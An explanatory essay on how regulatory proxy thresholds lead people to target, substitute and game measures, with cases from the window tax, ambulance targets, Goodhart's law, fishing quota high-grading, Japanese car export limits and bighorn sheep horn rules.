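# How Proxy Thresholds in Regulation Change Behaviour: Targeting, Substitution and Gaming in Fisheries, Emissions and AI

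## Proxies, thresholds and the ways people respond to them

Regulators often cannot measure what they want to affect, so they set a threshold on something they can measure, and people respond to the threshold. The English window tax, which William III introduced in 1696 as a rough tax on wealth, is an early, well-documented case. From 1747, occupants of a house with nine windows or fewer paid no window tax, while those with ten or more paid at least sixpence on every window. Schwab and Oates (2014), in *The Window Tax*, examined local tax records from the following decade for 493 houses, most of them in the market town of Ludlow. Houses with exactly nine windows made up 18.9% of the sample, while houses with eight and houses with ten each made up 4.3%.

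The *underlying quantity* is what the regulator wants to affect or tax. For the window tax, this was a household's wealth. The *proxy* is the measurable stand-in that the rule uses, in this case the number of windows. The *threshold* is the value of the proxy at which a legal duty, limit, tax or benefit begins or ends.

A *notch* is a threshold at which the cost or benefit jumps, so a tiny change in the proxy has a large effect. The tenth window cost its owner 60 pence a year, because it made the other nine taxable as well, while the eleventh cost only 6 pence. Many thresholds have no such jump. An income tax bracket, for example, usually raises the rate only on income above the line, so earning one pound over it adds almost nothing to the tax bill. Economists call this kind of threshold a *kink*.

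Lawmakers use thresholds in three ways. A *cap* limits a total, such as the tonnes of cod a vessel may land in a year. Each unit uses up part of the allowance, so the holder has a reason to think about which units to use it on. A *standard* limits a rate or a property that each item must satisfy, such as the grams of pollutant a car may emit per kilometre. It doesn't limit the number of items, so total pollution can double if people drive twice as many compliant cars. A *trigger* attaches duties or costs to everything beyond the line, as the window tax did, and as some laws now do for AI models trained with more than a set amount of computation. It forbids nothing by itself, so people can cross it and accept those duties or costs, or stay below it.

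### Why regulators settle for a proxy

Windows were easy to count because the "window peepers", as Schwab and Oates relate, could do it from outside. Under the earlier hearth tax, assessors had to enter homes to count the fireplaces, and householders hated it.

A proxy can also be available earlier than the outcome it stands for. In the 2000s, English ambulance services had a target of reaching 75% of potentially life-threatening calls within eight minutes. The government wanted fewer deaths, but survival becomes known later than response time, which is known as soon as the crew arrives, and it depends on much besides the ambulance. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* traces the reasoning behind the target to Scottish records of cardiac arrests that crews had reached within 14 minutes. Only 6% of those patients survived to leave hospital, and the analysts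 estimated that arrival within eight or five minutes would have raised the figure to between 8% and 10%.

Regulators also have to consider what will stand up in court. In *Buenas notches*, a study of thresholds in tax law, Slemrod (2013) calls measurable stand-ins "surrogate tax bases" and observes that a line limits disputes to the cases close to it but raises the stakes in those cases. Rules without such a line can be much messier. American tax law, for example, separates employees from independent contractors with a test of twenty factors, many of them difficult or impossible to measure. Even a proxy that can be counted needs a definition. Parliament never made clear what counted as a window for the window tax, and in 1848 a Cambridge professor paid tax on a hole in the wall of his coal cellar.

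### Errors that need no reaction

A proxy can fail even if nobody changes their behaviour in response to it. Adam Smith complained that, under the window tax, a country house with a rent of ten pounds might have more windows than a London house with a rent of five hundred. Taxing the poor country household is a *false positive*, because the rule applies to a case it was not meant to cover, and missing the rich London household is a *false negative*. Moving the threshold only trades one error for the other, since a higher exemption would have spared more poor families in the country but also let off more rich ones in town.

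Some proxies are so prone to both errors that they can only prompt an inquiry, not settle it. Bevan and Hood (2006) borrow the term "tin openers" for such indicators, as opposed to "dials", in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, a study of targets in English health care.

The size of the proxy error in the window tax is debatable. Alfred Marshall, writing long after Smith, thought windows a reasonable index of how a household lived. But as Schwab and Oates point out, neither Smith nor Marshall considered what people would do to avoid paying. Avoidance is a separate problem with separate remedies. Better statistics can reduce proxy error, but they don't stop householders from bricking up their windows, and a proxy that predicted wealth very well in past records could still be easy to manipulate.

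### How people respond

*Targeting* means filling a quantity limit with the most valuable units available. A fishing crew with a quota in tonnes earns more by filling it with the fish that sell for the most per tonne. The crew may stay within the quota and report every tonne honestly while changing only the mix of fish it lands.

*Substitution* means reducing what the rule measures while increasing something unmeasured that serves the same purpose. Slemrod gives an example from Indonesia, where motorcycles were taxed less than cars. Manufacturers developed a three-wheeled motorcycle with long benches at the back that seated up to eight passengers. Buyers could use it much like a car but paid the lower motorcycle tax.

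*Bunching* is an excess of cases just on the favourable side of a threshold, with a gap on the other side, as with the Ludlow houses. The term describes a pattern in the data whose cause still has to be established, so bunching can overlap with any of the other responses.

*Measurement gaming* means changing the recorded value of the proxy without a matching change in the real activity. Before 1747, householders commonly avoided window tax by boarding up windows until the collector had gone. Parliament then set a fine of 20 shillings for each window reopened without notice, which was 20 to 40 times the tax on it. Bricking up a window for good is not measurement gaming, because the house really does have one window fewer, even though the family is no poorer. Bevan and Hood use "gaming" more broadly, to include letting performance slip wherever no target applies.

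Measurement gaming can be legal. In one zone of Jerusalem in 2010, the yearly property tax was 40.68 shekels per square metre for flats of up to 120 square metres and 54.70 for larger ones, so the tax jumped by about 1,682 shekels at the threshold. Slemrod recounts an anecdote that some people bought two adjacent flats, each below the threshold, knocked down the wall between them, and lived in one large flat while paying the lower rate.

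Two other changes are easy to confuse with these responses. The first is *drift*, in which the link between the proxy and the underlying quantity weakens without anyone intending it as a response to the rule. If glass became cheap and modest houses acquired more windows, the window count would become a worse guide to wealth with or without a tax. The second is that the rule works. After carrying out an improvement plan, the London Ambulance Service went from reaching 40% of its most urgent calls within eight minutes to reaching 75.1%. If those times are accurate, that is the change the target was meant to cause.

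### Some hard cases

Suppose a factory cuts its emissions only on the days when an inspector measures them. This is measurement gaming, because the regulator takes the sampled days to represent the year, and the year's emissions have hardly changed. It can look like partial compliance because the readings are accurate and emissions do fall on those days. Now suppose the law limits emissions only in summer, when smog is worst, and the factory shifts production to winter. This is substitution from one season to another. The summer record is accurate, and if the regulator cares only about summer smog, the shift may be exactly what it wanted.

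The shape of a distribution near a threshold isn't enough to show whether people changed what was being measured or the measurements were false. We also need some knowledge of what people are able to change. Schwab and Oates cite a finding that the recorded heights of French conscripts followed a normal curve, except for a shortage of men just above 1.57 metres, the minimum height for the Imperial army, and an excess just below it. Since grown men cannot make themselves permanently shorter, the bunching suggests false records or men bending their knees when measured. The spike in the Ludlow window counts has much the same shape, but it comes from years when new fines had made evasion expensive, and Schwab and Oates take those counts to be roughly right.

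Critics also alleged that some ambulance trusts moved vehicles into densely populated areas, where crews could reach more callers within eight minutes, and left rural patients to wait longer. This involved no falsification. It may well serve the target's purpose if that is to save as many lives as possible, but not if the purpose is to provide access according to need wherever people live. A regulator cannot classify the response without having said which purpose the target has.

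### Goodhart, Campbell and a later classification

The best-known general statement about proxies under pressure comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began using the money supply to guide policy, hoping to control inflation. Each tended to choose the measure of money that had until then had the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. The British economist Charles Goodhart, in a later account that a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), accepts that the oil shock and the property boom and bust of 1973–74 would have weakened the relationships anyway, which is an example of drift. But he was struck that the relationships seemed to have broken down most for the measures the banks had chosen.

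At a conference in Sydney in July 1975, Goodhart remarked that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" to control something. The Reserve Bank of Australia published the paper in 1976. Goodhart describes the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern dropped the "tend to" and restated the idea more bluntly: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

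Chance could also explain at least part of his evidence. If each central bank picks the series with the steadiest record, some of that steadiness will have been luck, and the series will look worse afterwards even if nobody reacts to the target. Goodhart also notes that authorities like to show that they have met the targets they set, and may ignore manipulation they notice.

In the same decade, the American psychologist Donald Campbell made a wider claim about social statistics. The more officials use an indicator for decisions, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more apt to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). Goodhart's remark covers only the first of these effects. One of Campbell's examples was police forces under pressure to raise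 the share of crimes they solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, probably including some he had not committed. This corrupted both the crime figures and the justice system. Campbell took this evidence seriously but admitted that it was mostly anecdotal.

Manheim and Garrabrant tried to sort a loose family of sayings into categories, which they warn do not match what the original writers discussed. In their basic model, a regulator sees a metric *M* but not the goal *G*, and accepts every state of the world in which *M* is at least some threshold *c*. They distinguish four ways this selection can break the link between *M* and *G*.

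The *regressional* effect arises because *M* equals *G* plus noise, so selecting for high *M* also selects for high noise. If *G* and the noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a case that scores ten points above average on *M* will on average be only five points above average on *G*. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of intelligent agents, gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. It calls this effect the easiest to correct, using ordinary statistical methods, whereas Manheim and Garrabrant say that nobody can avoid it. Both can be right, because a scout can lower the estimate of a very tall player's ability, but the tallest players are still not necessarily the best.

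In the *extremal* effect, selection pushes into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. For example, when winds exceed what a gauge can record, its readings stop tracking the damage. In the *causal* effect, the regulator's own intervention breaks the link. Building many windmills where a model predicts strong wind, for instance, may slow the wind. The *adversarial* effect involves another agent with different goals, and it covers most targeting, substitution and measurement gaming. Drift falls outside the scheme because all four effects require someone to select or optimise.

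None of these works shows how large the effect is in a given case. Goodhart and Campbell state tendencies, and Manheim and Garrabrant do not specify the size of the noise. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, are more specific. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the gap between measure and goal takes extreme values, and that frequent extremes favour harm. A regulator would still have to know how that gap behaves in the case at hand, which is difficult because proxies are used when the underlying quantity is not easy to observe.

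The extent of gaming has to be estimated from particular cases, and even a good case leaves room for doubt. Inspectors who examined English ambulance records found that staff had "corrected" response times by hand in about a third of trusts. They estimated that the most dramatic corrections improved a trust's performance by at most 6%, while reported performance had risen by up to 20%. On those figures, most of the improvement was real. But the estimate covers only altered times. Trusts also decided which calls counted as life-threatening, and the share ranged from under 10% to over 50%, so they had wide scope to choose calls that a crew could reach in time. Bevan and Hood, who also looked at hospital waiting times, concluded that without systematic audits nobody knew how much of the reported progress in English health care was genuine.

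## Why a limit counted in units favours the most valuable units

A fishing crew with a quota of 100 tonnes uses up one kilogram of it for every kilogram it lands, whether the fish is cheap or expensive. If the crew could catch more than 100 tonnes, each kilogram it lands takes the place of another it could have landed. The *shadow price* of the quota is the extra profit the crew could make with one more kilogram of quota. If the crew can't fill its quota, the shadow price is zero, and economists say that the limit does not *bind*.

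The shadow price per kilogram is the same for all the fish, so it takes a larger share of the value of cheaper fish. A shadow price of £1.50 takes 30% of the value of fish that sell for £5 per kilogram, but 75% of the value of fish that sell for £2. If the shadow price rises above £2, the crew loses money by landing the cheaper fish, even though buyers would pay for them.

### When it pays to throw fish back

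Once a fish is on deck, the crew has already paid to catch it. Let *p* be the price of a kilogram of that fish, *λ* the shadow price of quota and *d* the cost of discarding a kilogram. Landing the fish leaves the crew with *p* − *λ*, and throwing it back leaves −*d*. The crew therefore discards when

*p* − *λ* < −*d*.

Suppose half the catch by weight is large fish worth £5 per kilogram and half is small fish worth £2. Catching costs £1 per kilogram and discarding costs 10p. If the crew lands everything, each kilogram of quota brings in £3.50 on average and costs £1 to fill, leaving a profit of £2.50. If the crew keeps only large fish, it has to catch two kilograms and discard one to fill the same quota, leaving £5 − £2 − £0.10 = £2.90. High-grading therefore adds 40p of profit per kilogram of quota, but it kills two kilograms of fish for each kilogram landed.

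The result depends heavily on the cost of fishing, because a crew that high-grades pays that cost twice:

| Cost of catching 1 kg | Profit per kg of quota if the crew lands everything | Profit per kg of quota if it keeps only large fish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| £1.00 | £2.50 | £2.90 |
| £1.40 | £2.10 | £2.10 |
| £2.00 | £1.50 | £0.90 |

The discard condition leads to the same results. When catching costs £1 and the crew lands everything, one more kilogram of quota is worth £2.50. Landing a kilogram of small fish then leaves the crew 50p worse off, while discarding it costs only 10p. When catching costs £2, quota is worth £1.50, so a kilogram of small fish is worth landing. High-grading would not pay even at a catching cost of £1 if large fish made up only a quarter of the catch, because the crew would have to catch four kilograms to land one kilogram of large fish.

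If discarded fish die, high-grading earns the crew in the first row £2.90 per kilogram of quota but only £1.45 per kilogram of fish killed. Landing everything earns £2.50 on either measure. A quota that counted every fish killed would therefore give the crew a reason to keep its whole catch.

The Icelandic economist Ragnar Arnason worked out a general version of this argument, which Sabuncu (1999) set out for Iceland's fisheries ministry in *Discarding Fish at Sea*. Some discarding makes sense even without a quota, because gutting, storing and landing a poor fish can cost more than it sells for. A tradable quota adds its shadow price to the cost of landing, which makes the incentive to discard too strong. Crews also have a small incentive not to discard, because killing extra fish reduces the stock they will fish later, but in a fishery with many boats most of that loss falls on other crews.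 Sabuncu describes checking landings as "regulating the wrong target" when the aim is to restrict catches.

A stronger incentive to discard doesn't always lead to more discarding. Crews may keep their whole catch because every fish is worth more than the quota it uses, or because discarding is banned and they expect to be caught. They may also be able to choose gear that avoids small fish. In Arnason's model with selective gear, a switch from open access to quotas can raise or lower discards. A crew that leaves small fish in the sea and fills its quota with large ones is still targeting, but without wasting fish.

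Now suppose the government takes 40% of the value of everything the crew lands, with no limit on weight. A kilogram of large fish leaves the crew £3 and a kilogram of small fish leaves £1.20. Large fish are still worth two and a half times as much as small ones, but landing either is better than paying 10p to throw it back. If handling costs nothing, no percentage below 100 would make a saleable fish worth discarding. A quota counted in money would have the same property.

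### Fixed charges and quality

The idea is older than tradable fishing quotas. In their 1964 textbook, the economists Armen Alchian and William Allen asked why good oranges and grapes make up a larger share of sales in New York than in California, where they grow. (The New Zealand Initiative's *Comparing (export) apples with apples* quotes the question.) They explained that shipping costs the same for good fruit and bad. Suppose that in California a pound of good grapes costs 10 cents and a pound of poor ones 5 cents, and that shipping adds 5 cents to each. A Californian who buys a pound of good grapes gives up two pounds of poor ones. A New Yorker pays 15 cents for the good grapes and 10 cents for the poor ones, and so gives up only a pound and a half of poor grapes for each pound of good ones.

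Two other economists, Gould and Segall, objected that a higher price for both grades of grapes could also change what else people buy, so the result might not hold. Borcherding and Silberberg, in *Shipping the Good Apples Out*, replied that it still holds if the two grades are close substitutes and relate to other goods in much the same way. These conditions are plausible for two grades of grapes, but less so for a small car and a luxury car.

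Yoram Barzel extended the argument to taxes in *An Alternative Approach to the Analysis of Taxation* (1976). A per-unit tax needs a definition of the unit, which usually covers only some of a product's features. Sellers can then redesign the product to put more of the untaxed features into each taxed unit, whereas Alchian and Allen's argument concerns buyers choosing among existing grades.

A tax proportional to price avoids this. Todd Nesbit, who explains both arguments using taxes on wine, points out that such a tax is the same share of the price for every grade of wine. He therefore expects people to buy less wine overall, without switching to better or worse bottles.

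Trade data give some support to the theory. In *Shipping the Good Apples Out*, Hummels and Skiba (2003) compared the prices that exporters charged in different countries for goods within the same narrow category. Prices were higher where shipping cost more, as they would be if exporters sent better goods there, and lower where tariffs were higher. A proportional tariff changes the mix only when there is also a fixed charge, such as shipping, because it then raises the total price of better goods by a larger percentage. If New York imposed a 100% tariff on the California price of the grapes, good grapes would cost 25 cents and poor ones 15 cents, including shipping. Good grapes would then cost 1.67 times as much as poor ones, up from 1.5 times, and some buyers would move back to the poor ones.

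### The limit on Japanese cars

In 1981 American car factories were laying off workers, and the Senate was considering a quota on Japanese cars. On 1 May the Japanese government announced a "voluntary" limit on the number of cars exported to the United States, regardless of their value. The limit was 1.68 million cars in the first year, with separate allowances for some utility vehicles and for Puerto Rico (Feenstra 1984, *Voluntary Export Restraint in U.S. Autos, 1980-81*). Japan's trade ministry divided the total among the manufacturers.

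Suppose the right to export one more car is worth $1,000. The economist Rodney Falvey argued that competing exporters would then add about $1,000 to the price of every model, because if one model earned a larger markup than another, they could gain by sending more of it and fewer of the other. An extra $1,000 is 25% of the price of a $4,000 car but only 10% of the price of a $10,000 car, so the expensive car becomes relatively cheaper. Boorstein and Feenstra (1987), in *Quality Upgrading and its Welfare Cost in U.S. Steel Imports, 1969-74*, proved that a quota raises the average quality of an import if its grades differ in price and buyers will switch between them. They also proved that a proportional tariff leaves quality unchanged in the same model.

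The average value of an imported Japanese car rose by 17.4% in the first year of the limit, after rising by about 6% a year from 1978 to 1980. Scarcity alone could have caused this jump, so Feenstra had to separate price increases for the same car from improvements in quality. He collected the list prices and specifications of 22 Japanese models and used a *hedonic regression* to estimate how prices varied with features such as weight, length, horsepower and air conditioning. He measured each car's quality by the price the regression predicted from its features.

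Between 1980 and 1981, the average price of the Japanese cars rose by 19.8% and their quality by 6.0%. To allow for general inflation, Feenstra subtracted the changes for small American cars, which were 11.4% and 0.7%. This left a price rise of 8.4 points, and better quality accounted for 5.3 of them, or about two-thirds. The Toyota Cressida and the Datsun 810 Maxima, two of the most expensive models, had the largest percentage gains in imports apart from one newly launched model. The Cressida became heavier and more powerful, while the Maxima became heavier and came with air conditioning and an automatic gearbox as standard.

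The two-thirds figure depends heavily on the comparison with small American cars. Feenstra chose them because their prices had risen less than those of larger American cars, which suggested to him that their makers had not used the limit to charge more. The price of large American cars rose by 16.8% and their quality by 4.7%. If we subtract those figures instead, quality accounts for only 1.3 of the remaining 3.0 points.

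A longer series shows much more upgrading. *Measuring the Welfare Effect of Quality Change* (Feenstra, 1993) reports that the price index for Japanese cars rose by 49% between 1980 and 1985, and the quality index by about 26%. The average quality of the cars sold, which also reflects buyers moving to better models, rose by 31%. So most of the upgrading seems to have come from manufacturers improving their models, as Barzel's argument suggests, and a smaller part from sales shifting towards models that were already expensive. Feenstra also estimated the premium that the limit added to each car, which corresponds roughly to the limit's shadow price. The premium rose from $434 in 1981 to $1,096 in 1984.

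The best evidence that the limit itself improved Japanese cars comes from small Japanese trucks, which faced a 25% tariff on their value instead of a limit on their number. Feenstra (1988), in *Quality Change Under Trade Restraints in Japanese Autos*, found substantial upgrading in cars between 1979 and 1985 but no clear change in the quality of trucks. This difference fits the theory, although truck buyers may simply have been less interested in comfort and equipment. The United States also negotiated a limit on the tonnage of steel imports from Japan and the European Community, and Boorstein and Feenstra found that import quality rose by 7.4% over 1969–74, mostly in the first year. It fell by 1.4% in the years that followed.

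Evidence from Europe, however, suggests that Japanese manufacturers may have been moving upmarket even without binding limits. Britain, France and Germany negotiated their own limits on Japanese cars. *Price, Quality and Welfare Effects of European VERs on Japanese Autos* reports that the quality of the cars sold in France and Germany rose between 1981 and 1983, before the French limit became strictly binding around 1984 and the German one in 1985.

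The American limit may not have been binding when the upgrading began. Imports in the first year came within about 800 vehicles of the total allowance of 1,832,500, which looks like strong evidence that it was. But Levinsohn, Berry and Pakes (1999), in *Voluntary Export Restraints on Automobiles*, point out that the recession and high interest rates weakened demand in the early 1980s. The Japanese ministry based each company's allocation at least loosely on its market share, so companies may have shipped cars to protect their future allocations. They could also store unsold cars in America until demand recovered.

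Levinsohn and colleagues estimated what tax per car would have raised prices as much as the limit did. Rysman (2009) reproduces their results in *Structural Econometrics in Industrial Organization*. The estimated tax was close to zero in 1981–83 and statistically distinguishable from zero only from 1986, which conflicts with Feenstra's estimates for the early years. One possible reason is that this type of model usually treats the features of cars as fixed, an assumption Rysman calls "controversial", whereas the limit may have changed those features.

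The later years are just as unclear. Aizcorbe (2007), in *Japanese exchange rates, export restraints, and auto prices in the 1980s*, used the value of the yen to test indirectly whether the limit was binding. If a limit fixes the number of imported cars, a stronger yen should reduce the exporters' profits without changing car prices in America. But after 1986, prices of many American models rose with the yen, so she concluded that the limit was no longer binding. Her results for the earlier years were inconclusive. Imports fell below the limit from 1987, which supports her conclusion, but Levinsohn and colleagues found their largest effects in that period.

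The upgrading of Japanese cars is well established, and the comparison with trucks makes it likely that the limit caused part of it, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much. Japanese manufacturers could also avoid the limit by building cars in the United States, because it did not apply to cars built there. Honda opened a plant in Ohio in 1982, and by 1990 vehicles from such factories made up nearly 10% of American sales of cars and light trucks.

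### Minimum horn size for bighorn rams

A hunting licence for bighorn sheep usually covers one ram, whatever its size, so a hunter who wants a trophy already has a reason to wait for one with large horns. Alberta law also sets a minimum horn size, which for many years was four-fifths of a full curl. Wildlife managers wanted hunters to spare young rams, but hunters can't reliably judge a ram's age from a distance, so the rule used horn curl as a proxy.

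But rams' horns grow at different speeds. A fast-growing ram can become legal to shoot at about four years old, before large horns begin to help it win many mates, so hunters can kill it before it has had much chance to breed. A slow-growing ram may stay illegal to shoot for most of its life.

Coltman, O'Donoghue, Jorgenson and colleagues (2003), in *Undesirable evolutionary consequences of trophy hunting*, claimed that trophy hunting had caused sheep to evolve at Ram Mountain in Alberta, where researchers had followed individual animals for 30 years. Rams there had become lighter, with smaller horns. Using a family tree of the population, Coltman and colleagues estimated each ram's *breeding value*, the inherited part of its size that it tends to pass on. The rams that hunters shot had higher breeding values than the rest, and the average breeding value had declined.

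The population had also become crowded during the study, and poorly fed rams grow smaller horns. In *The Misuse of BLUP in Ecology and Evolution*, Hadfield, Wilson, Garant and colleagues (2010) criticised this method of estimating breeding values in general, warning that the estimates can include the effects of environmental trends and appear more certain than they are. Traill, Schindler and Coulson (2014) modelled body weight at Ram Mountain in *Demography, not inheritance, drives phenotypic change in hunted bighorn sheep*, and attributed most of its decline to the environment and changes in the make-up of the population. Hedrick and colleagues (2014) replied in *Not surprisingly, no inheritance of a trait results in no evolution* that the model had in effect left inheritance out.

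Pigeon, Festa-Bianchet, Coltman and colleagues (2016), in *Intense selective hunting leads to artificial evolution in horn size*, studied Ram Mountain again using 39 years of data and methods that dealt better with the uncertainty. They again found a genetic decline in the length of rams' horns, and estimated a 9.9% probability that chance alone had produced it. This is reasonable evidence for evolution, but weaker than the 2003 paper suggested.

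Researchers now disagree mainly about how fast such evolution can be and how often it happens. Coulson, Schindler, Traill and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the evolutionary consequences of trophy hunting on a quantitative trait*, accept that trophy hunting can make horns evolve to be smaller. But they calculate that the fastest change possible under standard genetic assumptions is 10 to 100 times slower than the fastest changes other researchers have reported. Ram Mountain is also unusual, with a small population and intense hunting. LaSharr and colleagues (2019), in *Hunting, age structure, and horn size distribution in bighorn sheep*, found no decline in horn size for a given age in most of the hunting areas they examined.

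When horns grow more slowly, whether or not the cause is genetic, rams take longer to reach the legal curl. Festa-Bianchet and colleagues (2014) found that over 37 years, the rams that hunters shot across Alberta came to have smaller horns and be older. A minimum curl chosen to protect young rams can thus come to protect older ones as well, without any change in the law.

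## Fisheries quotas: what is landed and what is thrown back

Most fishing quotas limit the weight of fish that crews bring ashore, but regulators want to limit the number of fish that crews kill and the effect of those deaths on the stock. Inspectors can check landed weight with scales on the quay, and it is a good proxy if crews land what they catch. It becomes a poor proxy when crews throw fish back, because many of those fish die. A fleet that lands 100 tonnes of cod and throws back another 30 tonnes dead has killed 130 tonnes while staying within a quota of 100 tonnes.

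The missing 30 tonnes can also distort estimates of the stock's size, which scientists base partly on catches. If they see only landings, they don't know how many fish died, and they get a misleading picture of the dead fish's ages because crews mostly throw back small ones. Turner (1999), in *Uncertainty and the choice of quota program in a multi-product fishery*, calls this "data fouling" and warns that it can lead managers into mistakes in later seasons.

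### Why crews throw fish back

A crew that high-grades still has quota left and is saving it for more valuable fish.

*Over-quota discarding* begins when the quota for one species has run out but the crew keeps fishing for another. Dutch beam trawlers, which drag nets along the bottom of the North Sea, catch plaice and sole together. A crew with quota left only for sole can keep fishing and throw back every plaice, whatever its size.

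Crews also discard fish below the legal minimum size, often because the law forbids selling them. They catch these fish mainly because of the net they use. Plaice and sole have different shapes, so a mesh that suits sole can also hold undersized plaice.

A wider mesh would reduce discards of undersized fish, and letting crews buy more quota would reduce over-quota discards. But crews that can buy quota may still high-grade, because quota costs money.

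### Individual transferable quotas

Under a system of *individual transferable quotas*, the government sets a total allowable catch for a stock each year, and each quota holder owns a share of it. Someone with 0.1% of a 50,000-tonne total may land 50 tonnes that year, or lease or sell the right to someone else. Crews with their own shares don't have to race each other for fish, as they do when a whole fleet shares one limit.

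It can also take its time choosing which fish to land. In the 1990s Arnason and two other economists, Lee Anderson and Matthew Turner, showed that the price of quota could lead crews to high-grade, though not that it always would.

Turner's 1999 paper also compares ways of defining the quota. In the earlier example, half the crew's catch is large fish worth £5 per kilogram and half is small fish worth £2. Suppose discarding costs nothing. Under a single quota for total weight, high-grading is profitable if catching costs less than £1.50 per kilogram, because the crew must catch two kilograms to replace one kilogram of small fish with large ones, a gain of £3. If the crew instead has a separate quota for each grade and has filled only the one for small fish, it can land the extra kilogram of large fish without giving up any small fish. It then gains the full £5, so continuing to fish is profitable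 if catching costs less than £2.50 per kilogram.

Dividing a quota more finely can therefore cause more discarding if crews can't match their catch to the mix of quotas they hold. A quota measured in money avoids this, but the manager then can't influence which grades crews catch.

Trading can also reduce waste, because a crew that catches more fish than its quota allows can buy spare quota from another crew instead of throwing the excess away. A switch to transferable quotas could therefore increase high-grading while reducing over-quota discarding.

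### How researchers estimate discards

Discards leave no record on shore, so researchers have to estimate them in other ways. They can send observers out with the crews to measure the fish they keep and the fish they throw back. If the legal minimum is 27 centimetres but a crew keeps only half of its 30-centimetre fish, it is throwing back fish that it could legally sell. But crews may behave better with an observer on board. Researchers can also use interviews and logbooks, though these depend on the crew's honesty. Scientists can also compare the lengths of landed fish with those in samples of the catch, and economists have tried to infer discards from prices.

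For a worldwide review published in 2015, fisheries scientists screened 336 papers and found evidence of high-grading in 44 of them, from places as far apart as Greenland, Turkey and New Zealand. In 30 of the 44, the evidence came from observers on board. In 11, the original researchers had not mentioned high-grading, and the reviewers inferred it from the sizes of the fish.

Individual quotas existed in 18 of the 44 cases. This doesn't show that they are the main cause of high-grading, because "individual quotas" was one of the search terms and concern about them had prompted some of the research. Seven papers attributed high-grading to market conditions, and four to a lack of space in the hold. A similar search for over-quota discarding found only five clear cases, partly because many records don't show whether the crew still had quota when it threw the fish back.

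The reviewers concluded that high-grading is under-reported where quotas are tight. The EU banned it in 2009, and over the next few years inspectors made about 3,000 inspections at sea in the North Sea. They recorded about 350 infringements, one of them for high-grading. The reviewers thought it more likely that inspectors could not detect high-grading than that it was rare. An inspector has to catch the crew in the act, and sorting the catch doesn't take long.

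### A test on Icelandic cod

Iceland also bans discarding. Kristofferson and Rickertsen (2005), in *High-Grading in a Quota-Regulated Fishery*, looked for signs of it in Icelandic fish auction records. They had prices and quantities for three sizes of cod over 141 weeks from September 1998, a period when all quota trades went through a central market or used its prices. They studied boats that fished with nets separately from those that used long lines of baited hooks.

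Kristofferson and Rickertsen tested for high-grading by comparing landings of large and small fish. Large and small cod come up together, so if the price of large cod rises and crews fish more, landings of every size should rise in proportion, provided crews land everything they catch. On the net boats, however, a 1% rise in the price of large cod was associated with a 1.2% rise in landings of large cod and a 7% fall in landings of small cod. For both kinds of boat, they rejected the hypothesis that there was no high-grading.

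Kristofferson and Rickertsen then used their model to predict what crews would land if all sizes sold for the same price and quota were free, which would remove any reason to high-grade. They compared this with actual landings and, assuming that crews never discard the largest cod, estimated discards at 4.7% of landings for net boats and 2.7% for long-line boats. Iceland's Marine Research Institute, which compared the lengths of landed fish with samples of the catch, had estimated 3.0% and 1.0%. All four figures are small, and Kristofferson and Rickertsen call the two sets of estimates close, although theirs is nearly three times as high for the long-line boats.

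But crews can discard a large share of the fish of one size even when their overall discard rate is low. Small cod made up only about 1% of what the net boats landed, so on these estimates their crews threw back seven or eight of every ten small cod they caught, while the long-line crews threw back one or two in ten.

Prices help to explain why crews discarded so little besides small cod. Small cod sold for about 106 krónur a kilogram on average, barely more than the roughly 105 krónur that a kilogram of quota cost. After paying for quota, but before other costs, crews had 20 krónur a kilogram left from medium cod and 46 from large cod.

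The quota may not have caused all of the high-grading. When a boat's hold is full, swapping a small cod for a large one leaves the landed weight unchanged, so it uses no more quota. The main cost of the swap is the fuel needed to catch another fish. Quota prices should therefore affect discarding only on boats with room to spare, and fuel prices only on boats with a full hold. On the net boats both prices had an effect, which suggests their holds were full only some of the time. On the long-line boats Kristofferson and Rickertsen found an effect of fuel prices but no clear effect of quota prices.

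They conclude that Iceland's ban had dealt with high-grading effectively. Their data can't show this, because they had no period or fishery without a ban to compare. The rates might have been low anyway, because the net boats caught few small cod. The estimates could also be too high, since crews may have been able to seek out larger cod, which would change the mix of sizes landed without any discarding. But the test left out boats with Danish seines, another type of net, for which Icelandic scientists estimated discards at 7.6% of landings.

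### Red snapper in the Gulf of Mexico

Transferable quotas look even better compared with per-trip limits. Before 2007, American regulators limited commercial boats in the Gulf of Mexico to landing 2,000, 200 or zero pounds of red snapper per trip, depending on their permit, and closed the season for much of the year. In 2007 they replaced these rules with individual quotas.

Singh and Weninger (2017), in *Quota flexibility in multi-species fisheries*, compared skippers' reported catches and discards between 2005 and 2014. In 2005, boats with the 2,000-pound limit discarded 15% of the red snapper they caught, and boats with no red snapper permit discarded 22%. By 2008 every group was discarding 3% or 4%. The rate for boats that had no permit under the old system rose to 9% in 2011 but fell to 1% by 2014. Regulators cut the total allowable catch from 4.19 million pounds in 2006 to 2.30 million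 in 2008, so a higher catch limit can't explain the early fall in discards.

These figures come from the skippers' logbooks, and nobody could check the number of fish they reported. Some entries were plainly wrong, such as an average weight of 1,500 pounds for a red snapper. Singh and Weninger replaced the reported weights with averages from observers' records.

The study also counted only the discards that skippers blamed on closed seasons, landing limits or a lack of quota. Skippers could instead give "market conditions" as the reason, and high-grading would probably be recorded under that heading. The study is therefore good evidence that individual quotas reduced the waste caused by trip limits and closures, but it provides little evidence on whether they increased high-grading.

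### When high-grading pays

The claim that quotas cause mass discarding and the finding that discard rates are often low can both be true if they describe different fisheries or compare quotas with different alternatives. For example, crews under a tradable quota may discard less than they would under a trip limit, but more than they would with no limit.

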